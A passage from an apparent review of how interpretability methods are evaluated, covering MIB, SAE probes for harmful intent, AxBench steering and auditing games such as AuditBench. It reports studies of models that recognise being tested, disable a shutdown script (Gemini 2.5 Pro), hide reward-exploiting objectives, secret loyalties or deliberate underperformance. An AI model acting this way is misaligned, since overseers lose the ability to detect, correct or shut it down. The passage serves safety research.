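| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 94 |
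| Choice among the vector's own entries | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 86 |
| Choice among SAE features | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 80 |
| Whole vector | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 77 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinearity | 84 | 70 | 72 | – | – |
| DAS with a small neural network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | 95 |

DAS, the supervised method that did best on the carry variable in Llama, also did better than SAE features on every variable here. Supervision explains part of that advantage, since DAS can fit its directions to the variable, whereas the SAEs learned theirs from general text before anyone had chosen a variable. SAE features also did no better than the vector's own entries, which is a fairer comparison because the same mask-learning procedure selected from both. This is evidence against the claim that dictionaries supply the model's natural variables, at least for these dictionaries and variables. The results do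 not show why SAE features fell short, but the SAEs may have lacked a concept or split it into more features than the mask could find.

In the 2025 competition, a team led by Hirlimann tested two versions of DAS with added nonlinear functions. The gains for cities were large, up to 12 percentage points for a city's country. For the carry in addition, which DAS had not found convincingly either, the simpler version brought no gain.

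Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map can locate variables the model does not have, as Sutter and colleagues proved for unrestricted maps. Using the small neural network only during training may reduce that danger, but Arad and colleagues still want further checks that the features belong to the model rather than the map. The simple nonlinearity did about as well as the network, so most of the gain did not require much flexibility.

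Mueller and colleagues also mention SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) alone. It runs several tests on each SAE, including tests of feature absorption and the quality of automatic labels, and a version of RAVEL. Researchers can use it to choose between dictionaries, which matters because explained variance is an unreliable guide. But it evaluates features at only one place in the model and doesn't test whether they make a good circuit.

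### Two tracks without a common score

A method can lead MIB's circuit track without explaining what any part of its circuit does. In Llama-3.1, EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.00 on arithmetic, the best possible score, so by this measure it locates the arithmetic almost perfectly. But in the causal variable track, the best alignment for the carry reached 65%, which does not convincingly explain how the model adds.

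The helix and the collection of rules are competing accounts of how the model computes its answer, so no result in the circuit track could settle the disagreement. The causal variable track could help, but only after somebody writes each account as an algorithm whose variables can be swapped. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the tracks are separate and leave the joint problem to future work. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) criticises MIB and similar datasets for the same gap, because they evaluate where circuits are and leave people to explain the parts. It proposes a benchmark in which AI agents explain the components of a circuit and how they work together.

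Neither the published MIB baselines nor the 2025 competition entries include attribution graphs built from transcoders. JuntaLearner ranks attention heads. Arora and colleagues, who compared neurons with SAE features, tested RelP on MIB but noted that the benchmark's graph of heads and MLP layers is coarser than the units they were interested in.

MAttr comes closest to filling this gap. Its developers extended MIB with MLP activations and SAE features from Llama-3.1, treated separately at each token, and added four kinds of subject-verb agreement and four arithmetic tasks. They also gave the SAE's error term a score of its own. This puts components, neurons and features through one procedure, although transcoder features are still absent. (On the original tasks, the attribution methods disagreed mostly about how to rank the MLPs, which is also where the accounts of addition part.)

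Circuit sizes are hard to compare even on a shared benchmark. MAttr's circuits keep a given percentage of the available units. An MLP layer of Llama-3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons, so 1% is 143 neurons. For a dictionary with 32,768 features, 1% would be 328 features, more than twice as many, and a larger dictionary would allow still more.

### Proposals for common standards

Other proposals from 2026 concern the evidence behind interpretability claims in general. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes a unified framework for evaluating such claims, with five dimensions and a protocol that combines them. It also cites a growing literature in which researchers call for falsifiable and reproducible claims. A framework like this can get researchers to report the same kinds of evidence, which would help, but it doesn't provide a common test for neuron circuits and attribution graphs.

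The organisers of BlackboxNLP announced a reproducibility challenge for the 2026 workshop, which takes place in Budapest in late October. Participants take a published result and strengthen its baselines, remove parts of the method to see which ones matter, test it on other models and tasks, or change the evaluation. The organisers say they welcome negative results, and they refer to work in which SAEs, probes and causal analysis produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Replications would be especially useful for attribution graphs, because much of the evidence for them comes from one group of researchers.

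### What a joint test would require

A test could combine MIB's two tracks by swapping a variable inside an isolated circuit. Suppose a team submits a circuit for addition and claims that certain features in it hold the last digit of the answer. The grader runs the model on 17 + 25 but sets everything outside the circuit to its value on 61 + 12. Inside the circuit, the grader replaces only the named features, using their values from 30 + 47. If the team is right about both the circuit and the features, the model should answer 47, with the tens digit from 17 + 25 = 42 and the last digit from 30 + 47 = 77.

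A wrong answer of 42 would mean that the features don't hold the digit or that the circuit doesn't use them. An answer of 77 would mean that the features hold more than the digit, and an answer of 73, which is the third sum's answer, would mean that the circuit leaves out something essential. The score would be the share of such triples that give the predicted answer, plotted against the size of the circuit. This is the same test as in MIB's causal variable track if the circuit is the whole model, and it is close to the circuit track's test if there is no swap.

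An attribution graph usually covers one prompt, so researchers would have to merge graphs from the training prompts into one explanation of the task before benchmarking them. They would also need a rule for applying the features to the original model, where a CLT feature corresponds to additions at many layers. The grader should either ablate error nodes along with everything else outside the circuit or count them at full size. Otherwise, a graph could pass because of the part it doesn't explain.

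The test needs two versions, one with the attention weights fixed at their original values and one with them recomputed. The first would measure how well a graph describes what it is meant to cover, and the second would measure how much it misses. Component circuits should go through both versions too, so that the comparison is fair.

No formula converts heads, neurons and features into a common unit of size. The swap makes this less of a problem because it penalises units that are too coarse. An S-inhibition head counts as one unit but carries two signals, so replacing its whole output would change both even when the algorithm calls for changing only one. A team therefore could not win just by submitting a few large components. Reporting the number of units and links next to the score would at least let readers see how complex each explanation is.

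Models built from known programs, such as compiled or InterpBench models, would be a good starting point because the program fixes both the circuit and the variable that each part computes. Researchers could train SAEs and transcoders on these models, then check whether circuit analysis finds the right links, whether the dictionaries contain the program's variables, and whether an attribution graph shows the program's steps in the right order. They could also easily detect a CLT that skipped a step. These models are small and artificial, so researchers would then have to apply the swap test to the same three methods on an ordinary language model, with a randomly initialised copy as a control for maps that can find any variable anywhere.

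## Judging methods by what they help people find out or change

A joint benchmark would still grade an explanation by how well it matches the model. Some researchers prefer to measure how much a method helps with a task that has a checkable answer, such as detecting harmful requests or finding out a model's secret. On this view, the disagreement about how GPT-J adds matters mainly if one account lets people predict or change something that the other doesn't. Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic interpretability and list it among six research orientations, alongside the more ambitious aim of complete mechanistic understanding.

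### Google DeepMind's case for checkable tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. It measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilds activations at a given sparsity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team calls this a tactical mistake, because it was unclear what a lower but still nonzero reconstruction error made possible.

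Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, members of the same team, had set out the alternative in a March 2025 post. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, and they are unsure one exists, but an imperfect SAE can still be useful. They argued that if SAEs will ever help with hard problems such as detecting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that is difficult without them. They also wanted a task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability, so that other methods could compete on it.

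The December post turns this into a general procedure. Researchers choose a long-term goal, then a proxy task they can measure today that tracks progress toward it. If the goal is to identify hidden aims in future AI systems, one proxy task is to extract a known aim from a model trained to have it. Researchers try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and turn to complex ones only when those fail.

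One of the post's examples comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector (a direction in activation space) that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not produce a better one.

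In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Google DeepMind's team read the model's reasoning, which suggested it was confused about whether finishing a set of maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. When the team clarified in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team did not go on to examine the model's internals.

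Proxy tasks can also test understanding. If an explanation predicts that a small change to the prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively, researchers can make the change and check whether it does. Google DeepMind accepts tests like this as long as the prediction is about behaviour and not only about features. The team would judge attempts at full reverse-engineering by the same kind of result, though it does not want them to stop.

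Lindsey and colleagues, in a report co-written with Google DeepMind researchers, proposed several tests of this kind. One uses a set of models that each have something hidden in them, ranging from a single word to a complicated goal. Another would measure how long researchers using different tools take to go from noticing a strange behaviour to confirming the right explanation. They also ask which practical tasks need explanations as detailed as the attribution graphs for addition. If few do, much of the disagreement about addition may matter little in practice.

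### Probing for harmful requests

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in a user's request, which is usually done with a linear probe trained on labelled examples. An ordinary probe uses every coordinate of the activation, while a sparse SAE probe uses only a few features. The researchers expected the SAE probe to work better on unfamiliar data because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to learn accidental patterns.

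They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are text meant to make a model ignore its safety training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contains. The test set used jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training set.

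| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe | Nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar prompts |
| One SAE feature | Could not fit even the training prompts |
| About 20 SAE features | Did well on familiar kinds of prompt, clearly worse on unfamiliar ones |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Significantly worse than on the original activation for unfamiliar prompts |

The last row suggests that the SAE had lost information about harmful intent, so choosing better features could not have closed the whole gap. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap. Smith and colleagues say the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts.

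The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether a prompt ended in a bracket. The team removed these differences before the final comparison, which also helped the linear probes, since they might otherwise have learned them. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the differences without SAEs, given more time.

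*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports similar results for many datasets. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression on the original activations when labels were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data.

But a method that loses on average could still add something, so *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also tested SAE probes combined with other probes. It found no combination that consistently beat combinations of the simpler methods alone. SAEs at first seemed good at finding accidental patterns and low-quality data, but simple methods gave similar results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers write that improvements repeatedly appeared and then disappeared once they had looked hard for a strong baseline.

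Google DeepMind reduced its work on SAEs after these and similar results from other groups. Smith and colleagues say their own experiment would not have been enough to prompt this. They were more troubled that people had rarely found tasks where SAEs clearly beat the alternatives. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring failures that nobody understands, where there is no labelled dataset to train a probe on.

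### Steering in AxBench

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. With an SAE, the researcher sets the concept's feature to a fixed strength α at every token and adds back the reconstruction error. If z is the feature's normal strength and d its direction, the activation x becomes

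x + (α − z) d

Because the reconstruction error is added back unchanged, the edit moves the activation only along the direction d. A poor reconstruction therefore does no direct harm, and the outcome depends on the direction, its label and the strength of the edit.

A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and any rating of 0 makes the score 0. So a steered answer can fail because the steering is too weak to introduce the concept, or so strong that the text becomes incoherent.

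Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked best. SAEs did worse than simple alternatives, both at steering and at detecting whether a text contains a concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the labels were partly at fault. AxBench had used labels written by a language model. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched features with the tags users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large share of the tokens in posts with that tag and seldom active in other posts. They removed rare tags and features with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench, by their account, had used the same strength for all of them.

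On several forums, SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B now roughly matched the score AxBench reported for LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for the task. It still scored below prompting. The improvement also held in a layer that Jørgensen and Hansen had not used to tune their method, and it shrank only modestly when they stopped checking each feature's effect.

The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also did better with the new tags than with the old labels, so the tags were probably easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that easier labels alone would not explain why the gap between features and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed.

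But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the 50 best matches before testing them. The experiment shows that some features do what their labels predict, but it is weaker evidence that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept somebody needs. Labelling the features also requires tagged data, which removes some of the advantage of learning features without labels. Jørgensen and Hansen see the main value in research, where steering can confirm a feature's label, and they describe steering as controlled damage to the model.

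### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective or secret, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find out. The answer is known, so anyone can check the investigators' conclusion. Auditing games come closer to the purpose of interpretability than steering does, because the investigators have to discover something about the model.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers are rewarded and to conceal that it does so. Three of the four teams that audited the model found this hidden objective. Google DeepMind cites this as a case where SAEs proved useful, but an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. Four teams are too few to separate a tool's contribution from the skill of the people using it, and a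 team cannot repeat the audit once it knows the objective.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) compared tools without human teams, judging each by how well its output revealed a secret, such as a hidden word. In most of their settings the best tool was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the opening words of an answer and the model continues it. This needs no access to the model's activations. But prompting is not always enough. In a study by Taylor and colleagues (2025), investigators who could only exchange text with models could not identify which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

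*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger, repeatable version of the game. The researchers implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They trained some models on example conversations and others on invented documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter one, KTO, also penalises confessions. Each behaviour has four models, one for each combination of methods, which makes 56 in all.

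The investigator is an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in each condition it receives one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them describes the implanted behaviour. Every combination of tool and model gets 16 runs.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
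| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, free text completion, or having the model write the user's turn | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6%, 58.0% and 53.2% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The tools that use activations were SAEs, two kinds of steering, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer directly into logits, which show what words the activation makes more likely. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

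These five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same milder training, and they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with KTO training. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Despite these averages, there were a few clear successes. The agent discovered one model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 with an SAE, because features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about specific laws. But on the same model, the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the tools that only sample text.

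Since then, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has reported much better results with an improved honesty vector and steering method. On the document-trained models, the agent found 83% to 91% of the behaviours with steering, compared with 42% to 44% without it. The best text-only tool in AuditBench did about as well, reaching 87% and 83% on the same two groups. Steering can therefore help an investigator a great deal, at least on the models that are easiest to audit, and the original result reflected a poor version of the tool.

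### Whether the tool or the investigator deserves the credit

A skilled investigator may succeed despite a useless tool, or fail with a good one. AuditBench controls for the investigator's skill by testing the same agent with and without each tool. It also shows how often agents fail with good tools. For one model trained to cheat on programming tests, the SAE produced features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These features were a fairly direct clue to the hidden behaviour, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

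Some tools hurt the agent's performance by distracting it. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. Other tools were often ignored. Agents that could use free text completion never tried it in two thirds of their runs. Sheshadri and colleagues call this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. The low score for SAEs therefore applies to SAEs as presented to Claude Haiku 4.5, and a better agent or a person might get more from the same features.

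An auditing tool's score depends partly on whether investigators manage to use the tool, which is a reason not to treat a leaderboard of these tools as a ranking of how much each one reveals about a model. Defenders of the pragmatic view can accept this dependence, since a tool that nobody manages to use has little practical value. It would help to report separately whether the tool's output contained the answer and whether the investigator reached it.

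### Useful tools with false accounts

A method can also help investigators even if it describes the model's computation poorly. A feature labelled "AI regulation" may prompt an investigator to ask the model the right question, and the model's replies may then reveal the answer, even if the model never uses that feature. A dictionary that misses most of the true features, like several that Korznikov and colleagues trained on artificial data, might also provide good leads.

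Activation oracles have a version of this problem. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may use the model's internal state only to reconstruct the text near an activation, then answer from that text. Some wrong answers copy a word from the prompt or the question. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that oracles trained further on one particular model recovered that model's hidden concept less reliably.

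A pragmatist can reply that a lead only has to be worth checking. If an investigator confirms a suspicion by prompting the model, the tool's account doesn't need to be true. This approach works when confirmation is easy, as with a model that openly criticises AI laws when asked about them, but less well when a model behaves normally whenever somebody is checking, which is the case that most worries safety researchers.

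False alarms matter too, and AuditBench cannot measure them properly because every model in it has an implanted behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an auditor that reads a model's answers without knowing what to look for. When the prompt forbade an unmodified Llama 70B model to deny having a goal, the auditor concluded in only 8% of cases that the model had no hidden quirk. It typically reported a vague goal of keeping users engaged, which the model had made up. With two other prompts, the auditor found no quirk in about half of cases.

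Suppose that 10 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal. If an auditor detects nine of them but also reports a hidden goal in half of the other 990, only nine of its 504 reports are right. An auditing benchmark should therefore include unmodified models and count the false reports a tool leads investigators to make about them. This matters more when investigators get ten guesses per run, because one correct guess counts as success even if the other nine are wrong.

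### Implanted and naturally learned secrets

Researchers usually implant a behaviour with a short, narrow round of training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that such training leaves readable traces in a small part of the model's representations. A goal that emerged gradually over a model's whole training could be spread more widely and be harder to find. Some tools also use the original model for comparison, such as the versions of the logit lens and activation oracle in *How to train your model organism* (2026) that work on the difference between the two models' activations. An investigator of a naturally learned goal may have no earlier version without the goal to compare.

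The traces help text-only tools as well. Free text completion worked best on models that had learned from documents. In another case, the agent had a model write the user's part of a conversation, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This revealed that it had been trained to give only praise to Anthropic's researchers. Both tools seem to recover the training data more than the behaviour itself.

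AuditBench tests tools on four different groups of models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Results that hold across all four groups should be more likely to hold for natural behaviours, though nobody knows which group is most like natural behaviours.

Google DeepMind suggests real secrets as another option, such as harmful knowledge that a model has learned to withhold. The team is wary of implanted behaviours and asks for a stronger justification when a project relies on them. The Sonnet 4.5 case involved a natural behaviour, but the researchers had no known answer to compare with the 8%.

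### Whether checkable tasks narrow the research

*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports Google DeepMind's change of direction, warns that the more researchers optimise for a proxy task, the less success on it may reflect progress towards the actual goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which could score very well on a benchmark but fail on real deception. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when this happens.

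A reader replying to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to asking for practical benefits at all, since hardly anyone could have predicted the uses of the most important scientific discoveries. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin would have struggled to justify their work this way. Another reader answered that most progress comes from incremental work. Google DeepMind recommends exploring freely for a limited period, about two weeks in its own practice, and then testing the results on a task. Jack Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team behind the Sonnet 4.5 result, also finds such tasks useful for checking a finding at the end, but not for guiding the research along the way.

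That difference matters for circuit analysis and attribution graphs, whose main results so far are explanations. A two-week limit would rule out most of the work on the IOI circuit, but not the final test, in which Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the right name would cause errors.

### Which methods have faced these tests

Nearly all of this evidence concerns SAEs used one feature at a time. Smith and colleagues are also pessimistic about transcoders, but their experiment did not include any. The evidence also has little bearing on circuits built from features, because a probe only tests whether a concept is present, while a circuit is supposed to show how the model uses it.

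Feature circuits have had at least one practical test. Marks, Rager and colleagues used a feature circuit to find and remove gender-related features from a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Here too, the simple baseline of deleting gendered words from the text did well.

None of the probing, steering or auditing comparisons above includes attribution graphs or circuits of attention heads and MLP layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents graphs for a model with a hidden goal, but the researchers already knew the goal, so the study was not an auditing game. Google DeepMind nevertheless recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who can generate them easily.

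AuditBench in its present form would not suit circuit analysis or attribution graphs well. Its agent starts without knowing which of the model's answers are suspicious, whereas a circuit search needs a task and a graph needs a particular output to explain. The timed test that Lindsey and colleagues propose would fit better because it begins with a behaviour someone has already noticed. Four groups of investigators could receive the same strange answer, along with a component circuit, a list of SAE features, an attribution graph or only a chat window. Their explanations would count as correct if they predicted how the model responds to new prompts. Comparing the first three groups with the chat-only group would show how much they had gained from looking inside the model.
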